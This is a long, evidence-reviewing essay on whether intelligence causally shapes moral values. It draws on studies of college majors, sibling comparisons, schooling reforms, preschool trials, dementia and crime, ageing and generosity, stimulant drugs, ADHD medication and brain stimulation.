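In *College and the "Culture War"* (2021), Broćić and Miles used a survey that followed American teenagers from 2002–03, when they were 13 to 17, until they were 23 to 29. At the end, participants answered questions based on moral foundations theory. Broćić and Miles combined the answers about care and fairness into a measure of concern for others, and those about loyalty, authority and sanctity into a measure of concern for social order.

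Among the 2,012 people in this part of the study, those who had gone to college were about as concerned for others as those who had not. They were less concerned about social order, but the difference depended on what they had studied. People with a bachelor's degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences scored 0.34 standard deviations lower on this measure than people who had not gone to college, and those who went on to graduate study scored 0.42 lower. Students of science and engineering also scored lower, while students of business, agriculture or education did not differ significantly from people who had not gone to college.

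Broćić and Miles describe two explanations for why university might make people more liberal. On the cognitive hypothesis, students' attitudes change because they get better at abstract thinking and at seeing things from other people's point of view. On the socialization hypothesis, they pick up the norms of their field. The differences between fields seem to favour socialization. The cognitive hypothesis could explain them only if business students gained much less of these abilities than literature students, which is possible, but I know of no obvious reason to expect it.

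At 1.2 IQ points a year, a four-year degree would add about 5 points, which should move values by about 0.10 standard deviations. The difference in concern for social order among humanities, arts and social science graduates is more than three times as large. For intelligence to explain the whole difference, a gain of one standard deviation in intelligence would have to lower this concern by more than a full standard deviation.

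Some of the difference may have existed before these students went to university. Broćić and Miles adjusted for the teenagers' religiosity, school grades, attitudes to premarital sex and parents' politics, among other things. But the survey measured concern for others and for social order only once, at the end, so it can't show whether those concerns changed.

The evidence on moral relativism is better, because the survey covered it three times. Students of the humanities, arts and social sciences became more likely to agree that people should adjust their moral views as the world changes, but less likely to agree that there are "no definite rights and wrongs for everybody". This looks more like students learning a particular moral outlook and becoming confident in it than like students becoming more relativist as they get cleverer.

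Other researchers have since followed people before and after they chose a field of study. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2026) cite four recent papers that found that a person's field of study affects political attitudes and does not merely reflect earlier influences. The papers cover only a few countries and a limited set of attitudes.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

Comparing graduates with siblings who didn't graduate controls for whatever they share, including much of what leads people both to attend university and to hold liberal opinions. Simon (2022), in *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, made this comparison using British household surveys from 1994 to 2020. She scored attitudes from 1 (least liberal) to 5 (most liberal).

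Graduates were 0.426 points more liberal on gender roles than non-graduates. The gap fell to 0.176 after Simon adjusted for family background, earlier attitudes and other measured differences, and to 0.051 when she compared siblings. Before adjustment, graduates were also 0.367 points more concerned about the environment than non-graduates, but they were slightly less concerned than their siblings, by 0.118 points. Neither sibling difference was statistically significant.

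Simon's figures are too imprecise to support her claim, quoted in Times Higher Education, that "It's not uni that's making us liberal." The 95 percent confidence interval for the sibling difference in gender attitudes runs from about –0.08 to 0.18, so the data are compatible with no effect and, barely, with the 0.176 from the conventional analysis. Simon concludes in the paper that university has small effects, partly because an estimate of the same size would have been significant in a larger sample, but a larger sample would probably have produced a different estimate.

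Simon adjusted for people's occupations and for their cognitive ability, which the survey measured in only one year. Some graduates must have taken the ability test after finishing their degrees. If university had made them more intelligent and this had changed their attitudes, the adjustment would have removed part of the effect we are looking for.

Other studies conflict with Simon's. Ralph Scott analysed the British Cohort Study and found, according to Times Higher Education, that getting a degree makes people less authoritarian and less racially prejudiced, but more right-wing on economics. In the United States, Michael Prinzing, who has studied how political views shift during college, told PsyPost that the evidence for ideological effects is "remarkably mixed".

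### Reforms that kept pupils in school

Changes in the school-leaving age avoid most selection problems. In September 1972, the United Kingdom raised it from 15 to 16. As *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* points out, parents couldn't have foreseen the change when they conceived the first children affected. Those children should therefore resemble the ones in the school year above, on average, except that the law made some of them stay in school longer.

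Economists have used reforms like this one to study crime. Randi Hjalmarsson, Helena Holmlund and Matthew Lindquist found that when Sweden lengthened compulsory schooling, men became less likely to be convicted of a crime. This is much better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation between IQ and offending. But it shows an effect of schooling, and men can commit fewer crimes without caring more about other people.

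Daniel Hungerman studied Canadian laws on compulsory schooling and found that people who had to stay in school longer were less likely to identify with any religion as adults. Greater intelligence could be part of the reason, if better reasoners are more likely to question what their parents taught them. But school also gives children teachers and friends from outside their parents' church, which could have the same effect. And religious identity combines values with beliefs about what exists, so a woman could stop believing in God without caring any less about her neighbours.

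### Why the effect of schooling isn't the effect of intelligence

When a reform randomly gives some people more schooling, we can estimate the average effect of schooling but not of intelligence, because schooling changes other things about people too.

Schooling may change values by raising income, for example. *Multivariable two-sample Mendelian randomization estimates of the effects of intelligence and education* uses genetic variants to estimate the effects of intelligence and education separately. The direct effect of education on household income was between 2.0 and 6.6 times as large as that of intelligence, when each increased by one standard deviation. If this is roughly right, schooling makes people richer mainly in ways that don't depend on making them cleverer, such as by giving them qualifications. As people become richer, they may care more about low taxes, or less about keeping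 a steady job.

Schooling can also change values through peers and teachers. Schools reward children for taking turns and telling the truth, and punish them for fighting. A child can learn these norms without any gain in reasoning ability. She may come to care about them for their own sake, or just learn what to say when an adult asks.

If adjusting for intelligence measured after the extra schooling shrinks the estimated effect of schooling on values, the reduction is not necessarily the part due to intelligence. The reform assigned schooling at random, but not the resulting gains in intelligence. Of two people who received the same extra year, one may have gained more because she had a happier home, which may also have made her kinder. Adjusting for intelligence would then attribute part of the home's effect to intelligence.

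Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no study that had explicitly tested whether the IQ points people gain from education improve their health or careers. The question is even harder to answer for values, on which researchers have far less data.

### Preschool experiments

A few experiments have randomly assigned young children to attend preschool or not, then followed them for decades. The Perry Preschool project, which began in Michigan in the 1960s, studied poor Black children with low IQ scores. Those who attended the preschool soon had higher IQs than the control group, but most of the advantage disappeared within a few years. They still committed fewer crimes as adults. In 2013, James Heckman, Rodrigo Pinto and Peter Savelyev traced much of the benefit to a lasting reduction in aggressive and rule-breaking behaviour during childhood.

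Perry shows that a programme can change behaviour for decades without a lasting rise in IQ. Intelligence could still have played a role. A temporary advantage at six might have helped a boy enjoy his first year of school and get on with his teacher, with consequences that outlasted the advantage. But an IQ gain that had mostly vanished by middle childhood is a poor explanation for why participants obeyed the law as adults.

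The Abecedarian Project gave infants from poor families in North Carolina full-day educational childcare until they were five. About four decades later, Yi Luo and colleagues (2018) invited the participants to play games for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. The people who had received the childcare were more likely than the control group to refuse unequal splits, including those that favoured them.

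Someone who turns down the larger share gives up money to avoid an unequal result, so the choice is better evidence about values than a questionnaire, though she may want to look fair to the researchers. It's harder to say what produced the difference. Unlike in Perry, some of the IQ gain lasted into adulthood, so intelligence could have played a part. But the children had also spent their first five years in a group where adults expected them to share.

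An experiment near Chicago gives a clearer hint. Researchers randomly assigned children aged three or four to a full-time preschool, a programme that taught and paid their parents to help them learn, or a control group. When the children were seven or eight, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues studied how they chose to divide rewards. Preschool had made them more egalitarian, while the parenting programme had made them put more weight on increasing the total amount and less on fairness. Both programmes were meant to help children learn, but they moved preferences in different directions. This is hard to explain by how much each programme raised ability, but easy to explain if children who spend all day with other children learn to divide things equally.

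Most preschool experiments are too small to detect the effect that intelligence would plausibly have on values. An experiment with 60 children in each group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. Even if a preschool raised IQ by 10 points and the whole gain lasted, the yardstick would predict a change in values of only 0.20 standard deviations. So when a small experiment does find a clear change in values, the change is probably too large for intelligence to be the main cause, unless luck has exaggerated it.

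### Training working memory at school

Eva Berger and colleagues came closer to changing ability without changing the rest of school. They randomly assigned some classes of six- and seven-year-olds to do computer exercises for working memory during ordinary lessons. The trained and untrained classes otherwise had normal schooling, so the trained children got no new classmates or extra lessons about right and wrong.

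The children's working memory improved, and the gains lasted. About a year later, the trained children were also better at geometry, at a test of abstract reasoning and at holding back impulsive responses. The delay suggests that better working memory may have helped them learn more from their ordinary lessons. Other researchers dispute whether this kind of training improves anything beyond the tasks that people practise, so a replication would be useful.

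The reported gains are in abilities and self-control, not in what the children cared about. Self-control is easy to mistake for kindness, because a boy who has learned to stop himself before he acts may hit his classmates less often even if he is just as angry with them and no more concerned about hurting them.

Researchers could add a measure of values to an experiment like this, for example by letting children divide sweets between themselves and a stranger they will never meet. If the training raised intelligence by 3 IQ points, the yardstick would predict a change of 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably would take about 4,400 children in each group, and more if the researchers assigned whole classes to groups instead of individual children.

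## Do values change when ability declines?

Disease can lower a person's abilities far more than a year of schooling raises them. At 0.02 standard deviations per IQ point, the generous rate assumed for schooling, a woman who lost the equivalent of 45 points would shift by 0.9 standard deviations on a value such as concern for strangers, enough that her family would probably notice.

Because the losses are so large, researchers can learn something from a few hundred patients. But brain diseases rarely damage reasoning alone. If a man becomes less intelligent and less kind, the loss of intelligence may not have caused the unkindness. Researchers can partly address this problem by comparing diseases that attack different parts of the brain.

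### Two dementias

Alzheimer's disease, the most common form of dementia, typically impairs memory and reasoning early. Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) damages the frontal and temporal lobes and often changes people's conduct first. A considerate man may start to insult strangers, ignore his wife's distress or steal, while still doing fairly well on tests of memory and even planning.

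Liljegren, Naasan and colleagues (2015), in *Criminal Behavior in Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, found that misconduct was more common in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) than in Alzheimer's disease. They searched the notes of 2,397 patients at a San Francisco memory clinic for words such as "arrest", "shoplifting" and "trespass". They counted illegal acts, and breaches of decorum that might have had legal consequences, if the behaviour had begun during the illness. They found such behaviour in 37.4 percent of the 171 patients with bvFTD and 7.7 percent of the 545 with Alzheimer's disease. It was the first sign of illness in 14 percent of the bvFTD patients and 2 percent of the Alzheimer's patients. This is evidence against the idea that good conduct depends mainly on intelligence, because it should then deteriorate at least as quickly in Alzheimer's disease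 as in bvFTD.

The offences also differed in kind. About 15 percent of bvFTD patients had stolen something, compared with less than 1 percent of Alzheimer's patients, whose offences often resulted from confusion. One 83-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease technically stole groceries while trying to donate them to a food bank. She filled a trolley, found that the shop had no donation point, and wheeled the trolley out without paying, intending to take it to one across the street.

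Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, combined 14 studies covering 236,360 people with dementia or a related disease. The average rate of criminal behaviour across studies was 53 percent in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) and 12 percent in Alzheimer's disease. These averages are rough because only 339 of the patients had bvFTD and the studies defined criminal behaviour differently. Some counted only drunk driving or physical aggression, while others included urinating in public. Comparisons within the same study are more reliable, and they showed odds of criminal behaviour about eight times as high in bvFTD as in Alzheimer's disease.

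Part of this difference comes from how doctors diagnose bvFTD. Their criteria include uninhibited behaviour, loss of empathy and relatively good memory, so a group of bvFTD patients will contain many people who behave badly and remember well. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, largely avoided this problem by classifying 220 Swedish patients by what pathologists found in their brains after death. Criminal behaviour appeared in the medical records of 42 percent of those with frontotemporal dementia, a category that includes bvFTD and several related diseases, compared with 15 percent of those with Alzheimer's disease.

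Among the Swedish patients with frontotemporal dementia, the rate also depended on which abnormal protein had built up in the brain. It was 14 percent in patients with deposits of tau and 59 percent in the rest. The researchers suspect that the location of the deposits matters more than the type of protein, since many of the tau patients had diseases that mainly affect structures near the midline of the brain, including the brainstem.

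Liljegren's thesis reports that physical aggression, which the 2019 study left out, was more common in the Swedish patients with Alzheimer's disease than in those with frontotemporal dementia. An Alzheimer's patient who hits a nurse may have mistaken her for an intruder, so his aggression doesn't prove that he has stopped caring about other people. But the finding does show that a ranking of diseases by "moral" behaviour depends on which behaviours researchers count.

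### What relatives notice

Strohminger and Nichols (2015) asked 248 people, mostly patients' spouses, how a disease had changed someone they knew. The patients had frontotemporal dementia (76), Alzheimer's disease (114) or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (58). The last of these mainly destroys the ability to move and served as a comparison. Participants rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and compassion, and 15 traits that people do not regard as moral, including intelligence, curiosity and humour. They also answered questions about whether the patient still seemed like the same person.

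On a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 means the patient was completely "the same person underneath", the average rating was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. Severity doesn't seem to explain these differences, because participants said the three diseases had interfered with daily life about equally.

Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to test which changes best predicted a loss of identity. With the other changes held constant, each additional standard deviation of moral change was associated with 0.73 standard deviations more change in perceived identity. The figure was 0.15 for language difficulties and close to zero for memory loss and the non-moral traits.

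The study is useful for understanding the relation between intelligence and values because relatives could tell changes in patients' honesty and compassion apart from changes in their intelligence and curiosity. If these traits had always declined in step, the model could not have separated them. But the study is mainly about identity, and a wife who feels she has lost her husband may judge his character more harshly as a result. *The moral self and moral duties* points out that judgments of identity are also hard to separate from judgments of similarity, so "he's not the same person" may just mean that he is very different.

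The claim that memory loss has no measurable effect on identity also seems too strong. In the model for Alzheimer's patients, which measured memory with five questions instead of one, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but a sample of 114 patients could easily miss a moderate effect. Moral change was still the best predictor in this group, at 0.52, which suggests that relatives of some Alzheimer's patients had noticed moral changes too.

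### Frontal damage with a high IQ

In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient they called EVR. He had been a successful professional with a happy marriage until he developed a tumour beneath the frontal lobes. After surgeons removed it, he divorced twice and went bankrupt through failed business ventures. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests.

Damasio later called this condition "acquired sociopathy". Such patients seem to remember how they ought to behave. Saver and Damasio reported in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient* (1991) that a man with this kind of damage could still use his knowledge of social situations.

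Group studies have since linked these problems to particular regions. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, 9 with damage higher up and to the side, and 23 healthy people. Only the first group did worse than healthy people at reading emotions from nonverbal cues, but the second group was so small that the researchers could easily have missed a smaller deficit there. A man who cannot see that his wife is upset may behave as if he didn't care, even though he would comfort her if he knew.

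EVR's case shows that someone can keep a high IQ while his life deteriorates, but it is weaker evidence that his values changed. He mostly harmed himself, and adults with this kind of damage rarely steal or attack people. In a card game that imitates real-life decisions, they keep choosing the decks that pay well at first but lose more in the long run.

This looks like bad planning. By Bostrom's definition of intelligence, which includes planning, EVR may well have become less intelligent, even though his IQ didn't fall.

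### What a double dissociation shows

Neuropsychologists call it a double dissociation when some patients lose one ability and keep another, while other patients show the opposite pattern. Both patterns are needed to show that the two abilities don't depend on the same faculty. If conduct and memory did depend on one faculty, but behaving decently demanded more of it than remembering a shopping list, mild damage would impair conduct first, as in bvFTD. But then nobody could lose their memory first and still behave decently, as many people with early Alzheimer's disease do.

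So ability and moral conduct can change separately to a degree, but they are far from independent. More than half of the Swedish Alzheimer's patients behaved inappropriately at some point, though not necessarily criminally. In San Francisco, 23 of the 52 bvFTD offenders with a severity rating already had moderate or severe dementia when a doctor first noted their criminal behaviour, so their abilities had probably declined too.

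A double dissociation also doesn't prove that the two things never affect each other. A surgeon with failing eyesight may have steady hands, and a surgeon with a tremor may have perfect sight, but one who can't see the wound will still stitch it badly. Similarly, suppose that intelligence has a small effect on concern for others:

concern for others = 0.1 × intelligence + everything else

Suppose that raising a person's intelligence by 1 standard deviation raised their concern for others by 0.1 standard deviations. An Alzheimer's patient whose intelligence fell by 3 standard deviations would then lose 0.3 standard deviations of concern, which her family might not notice among so many other changes. If bvFTD directly damaged the other things that concern depends on, and lowered another patient's concern by 2 standard deviations, researchers would see a double dissociation, even though raising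 someone's intelligence would still make them slightly more caring.

The dementias are more informative about large effects. If the coefficient were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same Alzheimer's patient, and everyone else with a similar decline in ability, would lose 0.9 standard deviations of concern. That is hard to reconcile with the many patients who stay kind long after they can no longer manage their own affairs. This test is imprecise because neither the crime studies nor Strohminger and Nichols measured both reasoning and concern for others in the same patients.

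### Do patients care less, or just lose control?

Someone with bvFTD might care about other people as much as ever but be unable to stop himself from acting on impulse. The San Francisco researchers lean towards this explanation. They say that patients understand what they are doing, and sometimes say that it was wrong, but have lost the brain circuits that would have stopped them. Several of the Swedish patients agreed, when asked, that their crimes were inappropriate, but kept committing them and making excuses.

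But a patient can know that stealing is wrong and no longer mind doing it. People who lose their temper usually regret it afterwards, but one bvFTD patient who had become obsessed with asking strangers for their phone numbers told the police he felt no remorse. Poor self-control also doesn't explain why some patients become apathetic or cold, since a man who ignores his crying wife isn't giving in to an impulse. In the frontotemporal patients Strohminger and Nichols studied, apathy and loss of empathy tended to occur together with antisocial and uninhibited behaviour.

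Moral dilemmas are a better test because imaginary situations don't tempt the patient. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a systematic review, found that people with bvFTD are consistently more willing than others to accept harm for a better outcome. The review attributes this to a social and emotional deficit rather than a general failure of planning and control.

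But dilemmas don't measure only values either. The review also reports that bvFTD patients often mistake accidental harm for intentional harm. The most likely explanation is that many patients lose some self-control, some understanding of other people and some of their concern for them. Crime rates can't show how much each of these losses contributes.

### Do relatives and doctors exaggerate?

Most of this evidence depends on what families told doctors or researchers. Relatives may hide embarrassing incidents, or they may read about frontotemporal dementia and start to interpret ordinary behavior as selfish. The researchers who read the Swedish records knew each patient's diagnosis, which could have influenced what they counted as a crime.

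Police records are less prone to these biases. *Criminal Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline* (Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues, 2025) linked the health records of 92,189 Finnish patients to a police register of suspected crimes. The table compares its results with those from medical notes and from the caregiver interviews in *Guilty by suspicion?* (Diehl-Schmid, Perneczky and colleagues, 2013).

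| Source of information | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver interviews (Diehl-Schmid and colleagues; bvFTD only) | 54% | 12% |
| Medical records, Sweden (Liljegren and colleagues) | 42% | 15% |
| Clinic notes, San Francisco (Liljegren and colleagues; bvFTD only) | 37% | 8% |
| Police register, Finland, four years either side of diagnosis (Ginters and colleagues) | 15% | 6% |

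The rates are much lower in police data, partly because people don't report most rude or indecent behaviour to the police. Patients with frontotemporal dementia still have a higher rate than those with Alzheimer's disease, but the gap is much smaller. Age probably explains some of the remaining gap, since younger people commit more crimes. Among the Finnish patients with no recorded crimes, the average age at diagnosis was 72 for frontotemporal dementia and 81 for Alzheimer's disease.

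Ginters and colleagues studied patients with no recorded crime in the four years before diagnosis. In the four years after diagnosis, the rate adjusted for age and sex was 11.2 crimes per 1,000 person-years for frontotemporal dementia, 3.4 for Alzheimer's disease, and 9.2 for Lewy body dementias, which do not have the same reputation for changing people's morals. The difference that relatives and clinicians report between bvFTD and Alzheimer's disease is probably real, but police records give less reason to think that frontotemporal dementia is unique.

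### Do people become more generous as their reasoning slows?

Ordinary ageing brings a milder decline. Fluid ability, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, tends to fall in later adulthood, yet older people often seem more generous than younger ones. *The effect of conversation on altruism* describes a meta-analysis of 16 studies, with 1,581 participants, in which older adults were more altruistic, and a study of 408 people in Tokyo whose generosity and cooperation in economic games increased with age. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) note in *Are Older Adults More Prosocial Than Younger Adults?* that most of the literature supports this pattern, though some researchers have found exceptions.

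All of these findings come from comparing people of different ages, not from following the same people as they grew older. Today's 75-year-olds grew up under different conditions from today's 25-year-olds and may always have been more generous. Bjälkebring, Västfjäll and colleagues (2016) argue in *Response* that earlier studies probably overstated mental decline because people born later tend to score higher on ability tests. Differences between generations could therefore exaggerate both the fall in ability and the rise in generosity.

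*Older adults across the globe exhibit increased prosocial behavior* reports the largest comparison, which covered 46,576 people in 67 countries. It gives some reasons to think that differences between generations don't fully explain why older people were more prosocial. The link with age appeared across the world, and it remained after the researchers adjusted age for each country's life expectancy, which grouped together people born decades apart. The researchers accept that following the same people over time would be a better test. The effects were modest, and older people favoured their own country more than younger people did.

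Older people can also give more without caring more, because they have more to give. Kirwan, Chen and Carstensen (2025), in *Aging, Wealth, and Prosociality*, report that people aged 55 and over held 73 percent of American wealth in 2022. Among 7,694 Americans surveyed in 2023, older adults were more likely to donate to charity and gave larger amounts, but age accounted for only 1.3 percent of the variation in how much people gave. The survey has followed the same families for many years, so its data could be used to check whether individuals become more generous, but this analysis used a single year.

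Wealth matters less when everyone has the same money to give away. In *Greater Emotional Gain from Giving in Older Adults*, 74 people could donate some of their payment for taking part. The correlation between age and the amount donated was 0.21, which was not statistically significant, so the result is consistent with either no relation or a moderate one.

*Prosocial Behavior Increases with Age across Five Economic Games* mentions that most studies of children also find they become more generous and cooperative as they grow up. If both patterns are real, generosity rises in childhood, when reasoning improves, and again in later life, when reasoning declines. Intelligence can't be the main cause of both increases, but experience, security or a growing attachment to other people could be.

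### Is gaining ability the reverse of losing it?

Even a perfect study of decline would be an uncertain guide to what happens when someone becomes more intelligent. Sailors who get no vitamin C develop scurvy, but extra vitamin C does little for people who already eat well. Similarly, a severe loss of reasoning might make people less considerate because they can't work out what others need, even if most healthy adults already reason well enough to do this.

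Besides lowering ability, dementia may also leave a patient frightened, dependent on carers and unable to recognise her own children, any of which could change how she treats people. A healthy woman who became more intelligent would not go through the opposite of all these experiences.

It would be just as risky to conclude from an Alzheimer's patient who stays kind that values don't depend on intelligence. She formed her values over decades with a healthy brain, and may keep them out of habit after she has forgotten her reasons for them. She may hold on to them more firmly because she can no longer follow an argument against them. Someone who became more intelligent might notice conflicts between her values that she had missed, and change her mind.

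The effect of a frontal injury may depend on the age at which it happens. Two young adults had damage to the prefrontal cortex from before they were 16 months old, one from a road accident and the other from surgery for a tumour. Both had normal intellectual ability, stable homes, and siblings who behaved normally. Yet they stole, lied, threatened people and showed no remorse.

Adults with similar injuries can usually still explain what is right and wrong. These two patients reasoned about moral dilemmas like ten-year-olds, mainly in terms of avoiding punishment. Perhaps the adults had learned moral rules before their injuries, while these two never could. Two cases can't settle the matter, and they involve frontal damage rather than low intelligence. But they give us a reason to doubt that losing an ability in adulthood shows how much it contributed while a person's values were forming.

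## Do values change when drugs, brain stimulation or more thinking time improve performance?

The effects of a stimulant wear off within about a day, unlike those of schooling or dementia, so researchers can give someone the drug one week and a placebo the next, then compare her results. If a pill made people much more intelligent for an afternoon, this kind of trial would be one of the cleanest ways to study how intelligence affects values.

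No available drug seems to change people's values by improving their performance. Some drugs do change how people behave, and electrical brain stimulation and limits on thinking time may too. But it is hard to tell whether greater ability causes any of these changes, or whether they involve values.

### How much do stimulants help healthy people?

Doctors prescribe methylphenidate (Ritalin) and d-amphetamine for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and modafinil for narcolepsy, which makes people fall asleep during the day. Students and office workers also take these drugs hoping to think better. *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) pooled 47 studies that compared single doses with a placebo in healthy, rested adults. Modafinil raised scores on cognitive tests by 0.12 standard deviations on average,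 and methylphenidate by 0.21.

Methylphenidate helped people recall information (0.43), keep paying attention (0.42) and hold back impulsive responses (0.27), but showed no sign of helping them switch between tasks. Modafinil detectably improved only one of eight abilities, updating working memory (0.28). An earlier meta-analysis of 48 studies, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), also found small benefits from stimulants.

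The true effects may be smaller still, because Roberts and colleagues had to leave out 22 papers that lacked usable data, many of which had found no effect. But they seem too quick to conclude that d-amphetamine doesn't work. Their estimate for it was also 0.21, with a 95 percent confidence interval from –0.06 to 0.47, so the drug could be useless or twice as effective as methylphenidate.

If methylphenidate's average gain applied to general intelligence, it would equal about 3 IQ points, which by the conversion used for schooling would change someone's values by only 0.06 standard deviations. Testing the same people on and off the drug would make such a small change easier to detect than comparing two separate groups. If their scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.7, about 1,300 people would be enough to detect it, but most drug experiments have a few dozen.

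Better scores on simple tests may also fail to carry over to harder problems. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, gave 40 people a single dose of each of the three drugs and a placebo, in sessions at least a week apart. In each session, participants tried to fill a knapsack with the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. They found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. On methylphenidate, they spent about 29 seconds longer on each puzzle and moved more items in and out. But each move added less value, and across the three drugs the final knapsacks were worth slightly less than on the placebo. Bowman and colleagues conclude that participants on the drugs tried harder but searched more randomly.

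The drugs also affected people differently. Participants who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to gain less than average on the drugs, and vice versa. This result comes from 40 people and needs replication. If it is confirmed, the same drug can make one person better at solving problems and another worse, so the average change in people's values would mix the effects of gaining and losing ability.

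Stimulants seem to affect motivation as well as thinking, so if someone treats other people differently after taking methylphenidate, she may be no more intelligent than she was before she took it.

### Medication for ADHD and crime

Stimulants seem to help people with ADHD more than they help healthy people. Lichtenstein, Halldner and colleagues (2012), in *Medication for Attention Deficit-Hyperactivity Disorder and Criminality*, compared the same Swedish patients' crime rates on and off medication. Men's crime rate was 32 percent lower on medication, and women's was 41 percent lower. Genes and upbringing can't explain this difference, but other changes in a patient's life might. For example, a man who loses his job might stop taking his pills that month and steal because he has no money.

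Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries*, used the records of 148,581 Swedes newly diagnosed with ADHD to imitate a randomised trial. They studied convictions among those aged 15 or over. They made two copies of each patient's record, and assigned one to start medication within three months and stay on it, and the other never to start. They dropped a copy from the analysis as soon as the patient's actual treatment differed from the one assigned to that copy, and gave extra weight to similar patients who remained.

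Over the two years after an ADHD diagnosis, the rate of first convictions was 65.1 per 1,000 person-years with medication and 76.1 without. The reduction was 13 percent after adjustment, and 25 percent when Zhang and colleagues also counted repeat convictions. The benefit was larger for people who already had a criminal record. As a check, the researchers looked at type 1 diabetes, which the medication shouldn't affect, and found no significant difference. They acknowledge that the treated patients may still have differed in ways the registers don't record, such as the severity of their ADHD.

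Randomised trials could settle this, but there are hardly any. *A Remedy for Crime?*, a review of medication trials among prisoners with ADHD, found only one study that reported reoffending, and it had 25 participants.

Neither Swedish study measured patients' reasoning ability or values. Zhang and colleagues suggest that medication makes people less impulsive and more attentive, which could reduce crime even if their values and reasoning ability stayed the same. For example, a man who was always ashamed of getting into fights may just find it easier to walk away when he is on medication.

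Other results from the same study fit this explanation. Medication reduced the rate of transport accidents by an estimated 12 percent, almost the same as the reduction in first convictions, and most crashes presumably don't happen because the driver cares too little about other people. The rate of substance misuse was 15 percent lower, which could reduce convictions directly, because using illegal drugs is a crime in Sweden. Better self-control could explain the whole pattern, though some patients may also have come to care more about others.

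### Does methylphenidate make people more honest?

Honesty is easier to interpret when lies can't be detected. In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 151 healthy adults to take methylphenidate, a placebo or atomoxetine, an ADHD drug that works mainly through noradrenaline instead of dopamine. About 90 minutes later, each participant sat alone in a room, rolled a die under a cup 25 times and typed in the results. Before each roll, a computer announced which numbers would earn £1, so participants could earn more by lying.

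Participants who had taken methylphenidate cheated less when reporting dice rolls than those on the placebo, and changes in attention and mood didn't explain the difference. An honest group should report wins on about half its rolls, so the researchers could measure cheating across a group. They couldn't measure it in individuals, because about one honest person in nine would win 16 or more times by luck. So they couldn't tell whether the drug made most people slightly more honest or a few people much more honest.

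Methylphenidate's effect on honesty is probably too large for a gain in intelligence to explain. With about 50 people in each group, a difference has to reach roughly 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A gain of 3 IQ points would account for 0.06 standard deviations. Either chance exaggerated the result or the drug affected honesty in some other way.

Earlier findings also call for caution. Kappes and colleagues describe a study of 22 boys with ADHD in which methylphenidate increased cheating among those who took it on the first day of testing. They also cite experiments on other drugs that act on dopamine. Levodopa and tolcapone both increase dopamine activity, but levodopa made healthy adults less prosocial in some experiments, while tolcapone made people more egalitarian. A drug that reduces dopamine activity had opposite effects on selfishness in men and women.

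Such drugs may change how much people want money, how bad they feel about lying or how well they resist temptation. Any of these effects could change their behaviour without improving their reasoning. If a drug changed how much someone cared about a stranger, their values would really have changed, but we would learn nothing about the effect of intelligence.

### Stimulating the brain

Two of the researchers who worked on the methylphenidate experiment had already used dice to study how brain stimulation affects cheating. In *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017) passed a weak electric current through participants' scalps to make the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, more excitable. Cheating fell by more than half during the stimulation.

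The 145 participants did not seem to have changed their moral beliefs or become less interested in money, and the current had no effect on their impulsivity or willingness to take risks. In a follow-up experiment, lying earned money for another person instead of the liar, and stimulation no longer reduced lying. If the current had made people care more about honesty for its own sake, they should have lied less in both experiments, unless they thought lying on someone else's behalf was acceptable. It seems more likely that the current changed how they resolved a conflict between their own profit and a standard they already accepted.

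In 2006, Daria Knoch and colleagues disrupted the same region with magnetic pulses and then had participants play the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. Participants became more willing to accept unfair offers but still judged them to be very unfair, so the pulses changed their behaviour without changing their opinion of what was fair. Disrupting the left side did not have the same effect.

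Neither team set out to raise general ability, and there is little reason to think it changed. The British Psychological Society describes another experiment that tested this more directly. Reducing activity in part of the prefrontal cortex made participants better liars. They lied faster, sweated less and lied only when they needed to. But the same stimulation didn't affect their performance on the Stroop task, in which people must name the colour of the ink a word is printed in and ignore the word itself, for example by answering "red" when "blue" is printed in red ink. One task can't measure all of intelligence, but this is some evidence that stimulation can affect deception without affecting demanding mental work in general.

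Experiments on other moral behaviour have produced mixed results. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* describes one study in which exciting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex increased trust and cooperation, and another in which it reduced unprovoked aggression by 1.5 standard deviations, but only in men. Higher intelligence cannot plausibly explain a change that large, because by the same yardstick it would require a gain of 75 IQ points. The effect is also surprisingly large for a weak current, and it may shrink or disappear in a bigger study.

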